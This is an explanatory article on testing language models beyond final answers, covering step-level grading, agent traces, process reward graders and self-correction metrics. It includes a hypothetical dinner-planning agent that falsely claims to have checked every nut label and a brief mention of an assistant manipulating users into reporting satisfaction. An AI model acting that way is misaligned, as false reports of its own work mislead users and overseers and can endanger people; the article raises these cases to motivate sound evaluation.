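# Evaluating how language models work: tests of self-checking, consistency across turns and respect for physical constraints

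## What it means to score the process

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers and developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each result. Most widely used benchmarks score only the final answer, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models handle problems with many steps. The model gives a number or picks an option, a program compares it with a stored answer, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. Accuracy estimates 1 − R, where R = E[1{ŷ ≠ y*}] is the expected error rate, ŷ is the model's answer and y* is the correct one. The term 1{ŷ ≠ y*} equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Because R depends only on these two answers, accuracy doesn't measure how the model reached its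 answer.

Accuracy is therefore an outcome score, meaning that it depends only on the final answer or, for an agent, on the final state of the environment. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and changing records as it goes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the usual rule for such tasks, which is that the agent succeeds if the interaction ends in a state equivalent to a target state. The benchmark's builders obtain that target state from a reference sequence of tool calls.

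A process score depends on the steps, actions, statements or intermediate states that led to the outcome. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind gave early definitions of two error rates in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final number. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. They separated the two because anyone with an answer key can discard a solution with a wrong final number, but a flawed solution that reaches the right number is much harder to catch.

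### Four combinations of answer and work

Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. Mauboussin (2007) reproduces a grid by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker that combines the two, with cells labelled deserved success, bad break, dumb luck and poetic justice. The grid also applies to language models. In poker or investment, the decision and the result can differ in quality because of luck. With a language model, they can also differ because the model memorised the answer, because of the question's format, or because two errors cancelled out.

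A problem from Uesato and colleagues can illustrate all four cells. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days?

A model that reaches the right answer through sound work multiplies two by three to get six masks a day, then doubles that to get 12. The person relying on the model can reuse the method for other periods, such as five days, which would take 30 masks.

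The right answer can also come with unsound work. One of the models that Uesato and colleagues trained wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", added that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. An outcome score gives this solution full marks, though it would misinform a pupil who read it. The statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), considers this the most damaging cell of the grid, because people reward the result before anyone notices the flawed process. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to get the right answer this way. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that guessed the right option despite wrong steps, and others whose slightly wrong calculation still led them to the correct choice. Such a model's test score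 overstates how well it will do without the options or on questions it has not memorised.

Suppose instead that the model works out 12 correctly and then writes 21 on the answer line. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "contradictory reasoning" for correct reasoning that the final answer contradicts. The last line is wrong, but a reader can recover the right answer from the work, and a developer knows what to repair. Sound work can also fail a test because the test is too narrow. If an agent refuses a refund that company policy forbids, a test that counts only completed refunds records a failure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes this point about unsafe actions, where blocking the action can be the correct outcome.

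In the remaining cell, the model adds two and three, doubles the sum and answers 10. The outcome score correctly marks this as a failure but doesn't show where the model went wrong. That matters because a model that misread "every time" needs a different fix from one that cannot multiply.

### What a tester can examine

A longer task introduces the remaining terms. A user asks an agent to plan a dinner for six at seven o'clock and order the ingredients for no more than £60. She mentions in her first message that one guest cannot eat nuts and that she has one oven. Over the next few messages, she changes the starter, asks for a dessert, changes the dessert, and tells the agent to place the order.

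The trace is the recorded sequence of the model's visible reasoning, messages and actions on one task. Other writers call it a transcript, a trajectory or a log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by the British and American government AI testing institutes and other evaluators, lists responses, tool calls, reasoning text and metadata as parts of it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that testers add what the grader received, the criteria it applied and the grade it gave, so that others can examine the grading too.

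A trace divides into steps. In a written solution, a step is usually a line or a sentence. For agents, *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a triple, s = (h, a, r), where h is the thinking text, a is the action and r is the feedback that follows. For example, an agent completes one step when it writes that it needs the price of salmon, queries the shop and receives "£14".

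The state is everything that currently holds in the task: six guests, the dishes chosen so far, the contents of the basket, the temperature of the oven at a given minute of the plan. It also includes standing constraints, such as the nut restriction and the £60 limit, which the user states once and which apply until she changes or withdraws them. Cai and colleagues insist on separating the state from the trace, because the trace can show parts of the work without accurately recording the state. For example, an agent can write "total so far: £58" when the basket stands at £63.

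Process tests use four kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can establish. Written reasoning is the most detailed kind, and often the only place where a tester can find the first bad inference. But it is the least reliable, because the text may not record the computation that produced the answer, as Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022.

Actions are harder to embellish, because we can check whether the agent opened the ingredient list of the stock cubes. Liu and colleagues list faults that are visible in an agent's actions, including carrying on after an error message, writing to an outside record before resolving an ambiguity, and committing to a course of action on weak evidence. A run can contain any of these faults and still pass its final test, a mismatch Liu and colleagues call the Outcome–Process Gap. However, the record of actions does not show why the agent acted as it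 did.

With intermediate states, a tester can find faults that appear and then vanish, such as a forbidden item that stays in the basket for three messages. This requires an environment that can save its state along the way, or a plan explicit enough to simulate. The last kind of evidence is what the model reports about its own work, for instance that it has checked every label. Such a report proves nothing alone, so the tester has to compare it with the actions and states to confirm or refute it.

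### Checkers and judges

Either a checker or a judge turns this evidence into a score. A checker is a program, such as a solver, a simulator, a database comparison or a unit test, that decides correctness by fixed rules. A judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a rubric that lists scoring levels and explicit criteria for each. Anthropic's guide describes checkers as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but prone to reject valid work in an unexpected form. Judges can grade free-form text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. In the dinner example, a checker can test the £60 limit, but deciding whether the agent explained a substitution clearly requires a judge. Which one should check the nut restriction depends on whether the shop's database lists every ingredient.

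Checkers can grade reasoning as well as results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) translates the premises of a logic puzzle and each step of a model's solution into formal logic, then passes them to a theorem prover. To test a step, the prover adds the step's negation to the premises and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the step follows from the premises. In the paper's opening example, two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, reach the same correct conclusion. GPT-4o's reasoning is valid, but GPT-3.5-Turbo adds information that the premises do not supply and at one point contradicts them. A language model does the translating, so the checker still depends on a model for its input.

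Automated judges need more supervision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends comparing a judge's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating grading draws evaluators towards whatever machines can score easily. Process tests carry this risk because a program can easily count how often a model writes "let me check", but that count may be unrelated to whether the model checks its work.

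### Three abilities that a final answer can hide

The tests in the following sections concern three abilities. Self-auditing means that a model checks its own work for errors, including its report on whether the task is done. Consistency across turns means keeping to what the user and the model settled earlier in the conversation. Respect for physical constraints means proposing only what could actually happen, given time, space, heat, weight and the available equipment.

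Suppose a tester checks the dinner agent's final result and finds that the order went through, it cost less than £60, the quantities suit six people, the basket contains no nuts, and the plan has every dish ready by seven. The agent passes this test, but it may still have failed at self-checking, consistency across turns and respect for physical constraints.

The model told the user that it had read the label of every product, but the trace contains label look-ups for only two of the nine. The other seven happened to be free of nuts. The model failed to audit its own work accurately, and the same habit could put a guest in hospital if an unchecked product did contain nuts.

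When the user asked for a dessert, the agent suggested an almond tart, although the nut restriction still applied. She turned it down only because she preferred fruit, and the agent took the tart off the menu. The final basket therefore shows no sign of the agent's mistake.

The plan also calls for roasting a joint at 220 °C from 5:30 to 7:00 and baking a gratin at 160 °C from 6:00 to 6:40. Both dishes are scheduled to finish by the deadline, but one oven cannot hold both temperatures at once.

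A stricter outcome test would have caught the oven clash, because a program that simulates the evening minute by minute can detect it in the finished plan. Even the strictest inspection of the finished basket would not reveal the unread labels or the almond tart. Part of the argument for process scores is therefore an argument for better outcome checks, and a tester should try those first.

### The case for scoring outcomes alone

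Outcome scoring became standard for good reasons. Cai and colleagues grant that it is simple, objective and comparable across models. It also needs little labelling, since one stored answer per task works for every model. Uesato and colleagues report that labels for their training data took one to four tokens (word fragments) per question for a final answer, against hundreds for a written solution. The result is also hard to dispute. When an agent fails to make a reservation, its developer can question the task but can't deny that the booking is missing from the database.

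The strongest argument for scoring outcomes is probably that it leaves the agent free to choose its method. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. They advise grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, though they also recommend reading the transcripts, and grading them where the quality of the interaction matters. *DynSTEER* (2026) likewise objects that most existing tests of agents' trajectories compare the agent with a single reference path and so penalise legitimate alternatives. Evaluators can also score an outcome without understanding the method. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which engineers can rate by power consumption and area, while assessing each step would take detailed expert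 knowledge of layout design.

Their general rule is that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. They were writing about training, but the rule also works well for testing. The hard part is making the measure complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares a benchmark's scoring rule to what software engineers call a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a run passed. Such a rule always returns a verdict, but the verdict may not be valid, and the rule exists only where somebody has written down the right outcome in advance. Deployed services usually have no such record. In mathematics, a wrong step tends to make the answer wrong, so outcome and process scores mostly agree, but in other subjects bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting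 that they are satisfied.

### What a process score must add

Process scores are more expensive than outcome scores, and Cai and colleagues list their main drawbacks as the need for human annotation, methods that work in only one domain, and unreliable automatic checkers. The extra expense is justified only if a process score separates traces that the outcome score treats as equal, and if the fault it detects either does harm in itself, as a false report to the user does, or makes failure more likely on the next task. Clumsy but valid steps do neither, so penalizing them doesn't justify the expense.

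A process score should also leave the agent about as free to choose its method as an outcome score does. To do this, it should test conditions that every good solution must meet, instead of measuring resemblance to a reference solution. Any acceptable dinner plan keeps nuts off the menu at every turn, never sets one oven to two temperatures at once, and contains a look-up for each label the agent claims to have read. The agent can still choose the dishes and the order in which it plans them.

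Some process tests do not require labelled steps. In the method that Abbasloo (2026) proposes in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, a model answers a question, a second copy of the model argues for a contradictory answer, and the first copy then has to reconcile the two. The main score is the accuracy of the reconciled answer, which Abbasloo compares with the accuracy of the original, so scoring requires only the existing answer key. However, this measures whether the model keeps a correct answer when challenged, and it could keep one that it first reached by bad steps. Abbasloo accepts that such signals do not necessarily certify authentic reasoning.

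Testers who score both the answer and the work should report four counts, one for each combination of right or wrong answer and sound or flawed work. Averaging the two scores would lose this information. With equal weights, for example, a lucky success and a well-reasoned failure both score 0.5.

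## Scoring the steps of a written solution

Before a tester can fill in the four counts, someone has to judge whether the work behind each answer is sound. The trace error rate used by Uesato and colleagues is based on one verdict per solution, so a solution with one wrong step counts the same as one with ten. To get a more detailed score, the tester has to divide the solution into steps, decide what makes a step wrong, label every step and choose a metric. Each of these choices can change the result.

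### From steps to a score

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to have the model do it. For *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) told models to number each step and start it on a new line. For *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also asked for stepwise solutions and discarded those that packed the argument into a few long steps.

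A model can write numbered steps without doing the work. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models arithmetic procedures to carry out, and some outputs merely restated the procedure. Among outputs with the expected number of step markers, only 36.9% had every step right. When scoring steps, they therefore looked for the value the model gave as the result of each step.

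Deciding what makes a step wrong is harder, as an invented example shows. A school buys four boxes of 30 pencils and three boxes of 20 pens. It gives away a quarter of the pencils and shares everything else equally among ten classes. How many items does each class get? In the solution below, the model makes a division error in step 3, and every later step uses the result.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct value | Strict label | Local label |
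|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 30 = 120 pencils | 120 | right | right |
| 2 | 3 × 20 = 60 pens | 60 | right | right |
| 3 | 120 ÷ 4 = 40 pencils to give away | 30 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 120 − 40 = 80 pencils left | 90 | wrong | right |
| 5 | 80 + 60 = 140 items left | 150 | wrong | right |
| 6 | 140 ÷ 10 = 14 items per class | 15 | wrong | right |

Suppose step 3 of a solution gives a false number and steps 4 to 6 do valid arithmetic with it. Strict labelling, which Pandit and colleagues use, marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, so steps 4 to 6 are wrong too. Local labelling, which Panda and colleagues use, compares each step with the model's own earlier values, so it accepts steps 4 to 6. A step can also be true but unsupported, such as a lemma that a proof states without justification. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for such a step, because a competition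 marker wouldn't either.

Let T be the number of steps, let yₜ equal 1 if step t is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let k be the position of the first wrong step. Two metrics then describe the solution:

Step accuracy = (1/T) Σ yₜ

Correct prefix = (k − 1)/T, or 1 if no step is wrong

First-error accuracy describes a grader instead. If the grader examines N solutions and names step k̂ₙ as the first wrong step of solution n, or reports that there is none, then:

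First-error accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1{k̂ₙ = kₙ}

In the pencil problem, step accuracy is 2/6 (33%) with strict labels and 5/6 (83%) with local ones. The correct prefix is 2/6 with both. A grader scores 1 on this solution if it identifies step 3 as the first error. It scores 0 if it accepts steps 1 to 3 and rejects steps 4 to 6, even though those labels match the strict ones on five of the six steps.

A step accuracy therefore means little unless the tester also reports the labelling rule. The correct prefix doesn't depend on how the tester labels inherited errors, but it leaves out everything after the first mistake, including any recovery. Both metrics also depend on how the model divides its work into steps. If the model had written steps 4 to 6 on one line, its strict step accuracy and correct prefix would both have risen to 50%, although the arithmetic would have been no better.

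### Labels from human experts

Researchers first collected step labels in bulk to train graders. PRM800K, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. ProcessBench followed in 2024 as a test for graders, with about 3,400 cases ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For each case, the grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Most of the problems have a single short answer, which may have been in a grader's training data.

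Pandit and colleagues wanted a test in which knowing the answer would not help. They took 80 problems from competitions held in 2024 or later and had three leading models of 2025 attempt them. Of the 200 solutions they kept, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. Mathematicians with access to the official solutions labelled all 1,860 steps, and reviewers checked the labels in three further rounds. They marked 780 steps wrong. The work took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step.

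A model with good step accuracy may still write few correct proofs. According to the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues used the labels mainly to test 29 graders. Since 58% of the steps are right, a grader that approves everything would be 58% accurate. To prevent this, they calculate the share of right steps that the grader approves (TPR) and the share of wrong steps that it rejects (TNR), then take the harmonic mean:

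Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A grader that approves everything has a TNR of zero, so its balanced F1 is also zero. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to this. Its balanced F1 was 24.7 and its plain average of TPR and TNR was 56.2, which together imply that it approved about 98% of the right steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 on single steps and 89.5 on whole solutions, but only 69.7 when it had to name the first error. Whole solutions are easier to grade because a grader can correctly reject a bad proof even if it objects to the wrong line. One process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models probably do better.

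Agents need a different labelling scheme, because a sensible action can fail to achieve anything. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five agents on tasks such as web research and customer service, and counted each agent message as a step. Experts labelled the 8,509 steps +1 if correct and useful, 0 if reasonable but of little effect, and −1 if wrong or harmful. For example, a step that tries a valid web address and gets a "page not found" error is labelled 0. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. The step that corrects the mistake gets +1.

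Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult labels from three language models, which matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. Fan and colleagues found that models used as graders tend to be too generous and have trouble telling a harmless exploratory step from an error.

Even in successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks. Step accuracy also favors agents that give up early. The smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks. An agent that takes two good steps, makes a mistake and quits has a step accuracy of 67%. An agent that takes five good steps, errs on the sixth and carries the error through to the tenth gets further but scores only 50%. Testers should therefore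 compare step accuracies only between runs of similar length, or report them alongside the success rate.

### Problems with a known derivation

Expert labels apply only to the solutions the experts read, so a new model's solutions need new labels. A tester can avoid relabeling by generating problems with a program that also computes every intermediate result.

Panda and colleagues used the most restrictive version, in which the prompt spells out the whole procedure. The model receives two numbers and a list of instructions, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", to carry out in order. The procedures have between 5 and 95 steps, and the researchers also varied how far back each step's inputs came from. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 55,000 problems. Average accuracy on the final answer fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Among the ten models that showed their steps in at least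 half of their outputs, the correct prefix fell from 89% to 28%.

Most first errors were arithmetic mistakes. But the share that came from losing track of the procedure, for instance by skipping a step or using the wrong variable, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures grew longer. Scoring only the final answers would have missed this shift, as well as the fact that seven of the ten models answered 12% to 20% of the problems correctly despite a wrong step. This can happen when the error is in a variable that doesn't affect the result.

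Some of these errors are minor. The researchers allowed a deviation of 0.1% per step, and when they relaxed this to 1%, the correct prefix of one model, Magistral Small, rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. Their prompt was also ambiguous, since it asked both for all intermediate steps and for output containing only the final answer. This may be why gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model overall, showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. Step scores cover only the steps a model writes down, and it may have reached the answer another way.

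In *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model has to find the derivation itself. A program generates a small set of facts and rules for each problem. One rule might be that if Ann rejects Bob, then Bob's coldness is three times Ann's warmth minus nine. The program works backwards from the question, adding a rule that could answer it, then facts or further rules that satisfy that rule's conditions. When the chain is long enough, the program works forwards through it to compute every intermediate conclusion. It then adds irrelevant facts and rules as distractions, rejecting any that would contradict the rest.

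The researchers grade a solution by checking whether the facts cited in each step satisfy the rule it applies, and whether the conclusion is right. The resulting process score differed between problem sets with equal outcome scores. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.6% of problems correctly both when derivations were one to three steps deep and when they were four to six deep with more conditions per rule, but its process score fell from 91.9 to 76.4. On the hardest set, with seven to ten steps, GPT-5 mini answered 54.8% correctly and had a process score of 23.2.

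Some solutions reached the right answer despite real mistakes. For instance, if the answer is the larger of two numbers, a model can miscalculate the smaller one and still be right. But models also had to summarise their reasoning in a strict format, citing every fact they used, and a small language model helped to extract the steps. One small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, answered 65% of the easiest problems correctly with a process score below 5. A score that low probably partly reflects trouble with the format.

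Gull and colleagues check intermediate results instead of whole steps. Engineers wrote 150 templates, each a short program that draws realistic values, poses a problem and works out the solution. The quantities that the program computes along the way, and that the question does not give, are the milestones. If M is the set of milestones and R the set that the model's solution reaches, then:

Milestone coverage = |R| / |M|

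A program searches the solution for each milestone's value, allowing a 0.5% deviation and different units. If it finds no match, a judge decides whether the solution reached the milestone in another form. On one problem about gas viscosity, a model gave the wrong answer but reached three of seven milestones, so its coverage was 43%. A separate program recalculates the arithmetic shown in the solution.

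In results from October 2026, checking the steps revealed a difference between two models with nearly perfect scores on final answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, but the arithmetic program flagged a faulty calculation in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 5 displayed more calculations per solution (5.3 against 3.3), but not enough to explain the gap. Across all the models, an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags on which they reached a decision.

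The judge was much less reliable. Gull and colleagues had it look for errors in the remaining steps and compared its verdicts with expert labels on 300 solutions. In solutions that reached the correct answer, it flagged 15 steps, but only 7 contained real errors. With so few cases, the true share of flagged steps that contain real errors could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

A low share is expected here because wrong steps are rare in solutions that end correctly. Suppose 20 steps in a thousand are wrong, and a judge catches half of them but also flags 1% of the correct steps. It would flag about 20 steps, and about half of those flags would be false. A tester who wants to count lucky successes should therefore have a person confirm the judge's flags.

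The judge and the arithmetic program together found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. Gull and colleagues also inserted 60 misstated rules into sound solutions without changing any digits. One step defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, then correctly divided area by perimeter. The programs caught none of the 60, and none of the four judges tested caught many more than a third.

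### Valid routes that the reference does not take

A known derivation is only one way to solve a problem. In the pencil problem, a model could take three quarters of 120 to get 90 pencils, give each class 9 pencils and 6 pens, and answer 15 without writing down the 30 pencils given away or the 150 items left. If the milestones were the six values in the table, this correct solution would score 67%.

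The same thing happened in EngTrace. One question gives the velocity of a fluid as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity (the local rate of spin) at a point where x = 1.3. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. A model first simplified the formula to 3x, then computed 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its answer and reasoning were correct, but its coverage was one in three.

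Gull and colleagues could have avoided this penalty by giving credit when their judge marked a milestone as unnecessary for a solution's route. They decided against this after testing the judge with 88 altered values that the solutions did not contain. The judge never marked one of these values as reached, but it marked a quarter of them as unnecessary, so giving credit for that would have rewarded missing work.

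Gull and colleagues also calculated coverage without the excused milestones. It rises from 92.2% to 98.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 89.9% to 98.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which shrinks the gap between them from 2.3 percentage points to 0.2. Most of the original gap came from differences in how closely the models followed the reference, so the researchers warn against reading coverage as a measure of sound reasoning.

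The grading rule in LogiNumSynth is more generous. A solution gets full marks if every step is valid and the answer is right, whatever route it takes. Liu and colleagues can allow this because their program guarantees that no two valid routes contradict each other. But if the answer is wrong, the model earns credit only for conclusions that appear in the reference derivation. A model that makes a mistake on the last step of an unusual route can therefore lose nearly all credit, while one that makes the same mistake on the reference route loses credit for only one step. The researchers describe the rule more loosely in their main text, as accepting any different path that ends in the right answer, which would also accept right answers reached through invalid steps.

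Panda and colleagues avoid the problem by prescribing the procedure, so any departure from it counts as an error. This is fair when testing whether a model can follow instructions, but it doesn't measure whether the model can choose a good method.

Pandit and colleagues use human experts, who can judge an unfamiliar step on its merits, so they need no rule for solutions that take an alternative route. However, each new solution takes hours of expert time to score. Zheng and colleagues use a theorem prover, which doesn't need such a rule either and costs far less, but it works only where a model can translate the problem into formal logic.

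For most other subjects, testers will have to use milestones and choose them carefully. Before testing any model, they can check the milestones by scoring several correct solutions that use different methods. If a correct solution loses marks, at least one milestone is specific to a method and not required by the problem, and the tester should remove it or accept an equivalent. In the pencil problem, this would leave few milestones besides the answer, which suggests that short problems are poorly suited to this kind of test.

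## Testing whether a model finds and corrects its own errors

Unlike the graders in the previous section, a model performing a self-audit examines its own work and may then revise it. Researchers often report the result as one self-correction score, such as accuracy after revision minus accuracy before. That score combines three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the mistake and repairing it. Developers need to measure these separately, because a model that overlooks its errors needs different training from one that notices them but can't fix them.

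The score also depends on what information the model is given. In unaided review, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only the task, its own answer and a request to check it. In review with outside feedback, it also gets something like an error message or a list of missing points. This feedback helps the model notice and locate errors, so scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

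### Noticing, locating and repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems, then separately tested whether each model could recognise and correct its wrong solutions. One prompt asked the model whether its solution was correct, and another asked it to check the solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct more errors than it recognises because it may respond to the second prompt by solving the problem again, sometimes correctly.

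Li also asked each model to locate its mistake, then gave it that location as a hint. The hint lowered Haiku's correction rate from 29% to 13% and GPT-3.5's from 27% to 15%, probably because the models often named the wrong step. The third model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without, which contradicts Li's statement that hints hurt every model. So few errors give only weak support to this difference and to Li's main claim that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes.

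A bigger problem with the noticing score is that Li tested it only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. A useful test also has to include correct solutions and count how many the model changes to wrong ones.

### Counting repairs against damage

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 160 right. It then audits all 200 answers and flags 24 of the 40 wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. It revises the answers it flagged, which fixes 15 wrong answers and breaks 8 right ones. Four figures describe the result:

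Hit rate = 24/40 = 60%

False-alarm rate = 16/160 = 10%

Verdict accuracy = (24 + 144)/200 = 84%

Final accuracy = (160 + 15 − 8)/200 = 83.5%

The verdict accuracy counts the 24 wrong answers that the model flagged and the 144 right answers that it left alone. A model that approved every answer would score 80% without finding any errors, so the verdict accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The final accuracy is 3.5 percentage points above the original 80%, but that is a net gain, and eight people who had a right answer lost it.

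We can also work out when such an audit pays off. Let p be the accuracy before revision, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let r be the share of flagged wrong answers that revision fixes (15/24 = 62.5%) and b the share of flagged right answers that it breaks (8/16 = 50%). If the model revises only what it flags, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − p)hr − pfb

In the example, this is 0.075 − 0.04 = 0.035. Suppose the questions are easier, so the model gets 95% right at first, and the other rates stay the same. There are then fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break, and accuracy falls to about 92%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 88%. The same auditing ability can produce a gain on a hard benchmark and a loss on an easy one. This is a good reason to report h, f, r and b instead of only the change in accuracy.

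If the model also says which step is wrong, the tester can score its location with the first-error accuracy from the previous section.

### Early studies of unaided review

In 2023, several research groups reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains in reasoning came from how the tests were set up. Some tests had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model could correct wrong answers but never change right ones. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

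Given the formula above, we would expect accuracy to fall from such a high starting point, but weaker models lost accuracy too. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant enough that a model can switch to one when told to reconsider.

Huang and colleagues identified two other unfair comparisons. In the first, review used extra calls to the model that could have gone towards new attempts. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem, producing nine responses in total, they scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In the second, a writing task, the review prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt did. Once the researchers put the full requirements in the original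 prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and review lowered the score to 75.1%. A test of unaided review should therefore withhold the answer key, state the full task from the start, and include a baseline that uses the same number of calls for new attempts.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately, using a dataset they built called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words and evaluating arithmetic expressions, each labelled with its first logical error, if any. The tasks need no expertise, and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on four of them. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it located the error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers told a model where the error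 was, it could usually correct the solution, so they concluded that the main difficulty was finding mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues also found that asking about each step separately, and having the model reason before each verdict, made it much more likely to find fault with solutions that had no mistake. They suggest that every extra check is another chance to report an error that isn't there. Most of the models were checking PaLM 2's work rather than their own, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can find errors, not whether it finds its own.

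### The same error in two places

A model may miss its own error because it doesn't know enough to recognize it, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. The user asks a question in both conditions, but the wrong answer appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, where Tsui inserts it and the model continues from it. Most commercial providers don't allow users to write the start of a reply. In one example, a model whose reply began with the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 ended its reply there. When the user made the same claim, the model explained that the answer was 2.

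The blind spot is the share of the model's ability to correct an error that is lost when the error stands in its own reply:

Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Each P is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer. If the model never corrects the error in the user's message, the blind spot counts as zero, because the model showed no ability to correct errors that it could then lose. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

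Tsui used three datasets. SCLI5 consists of trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each paired with an obviously wrong answer. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into one step of a solution to each school word problem, and a second model confirmed that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains errors that language models actually made on harder mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models that were not trained to reason at length before answering.

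| Dataset | Items | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Same reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B recovered from only 0.4%.

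Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. This result doesn't justify adding "Wait" to every answer, because every item in the test starts from an error. Reconsidering can therefore only help, and the test can't estimate the false-alarm rate.

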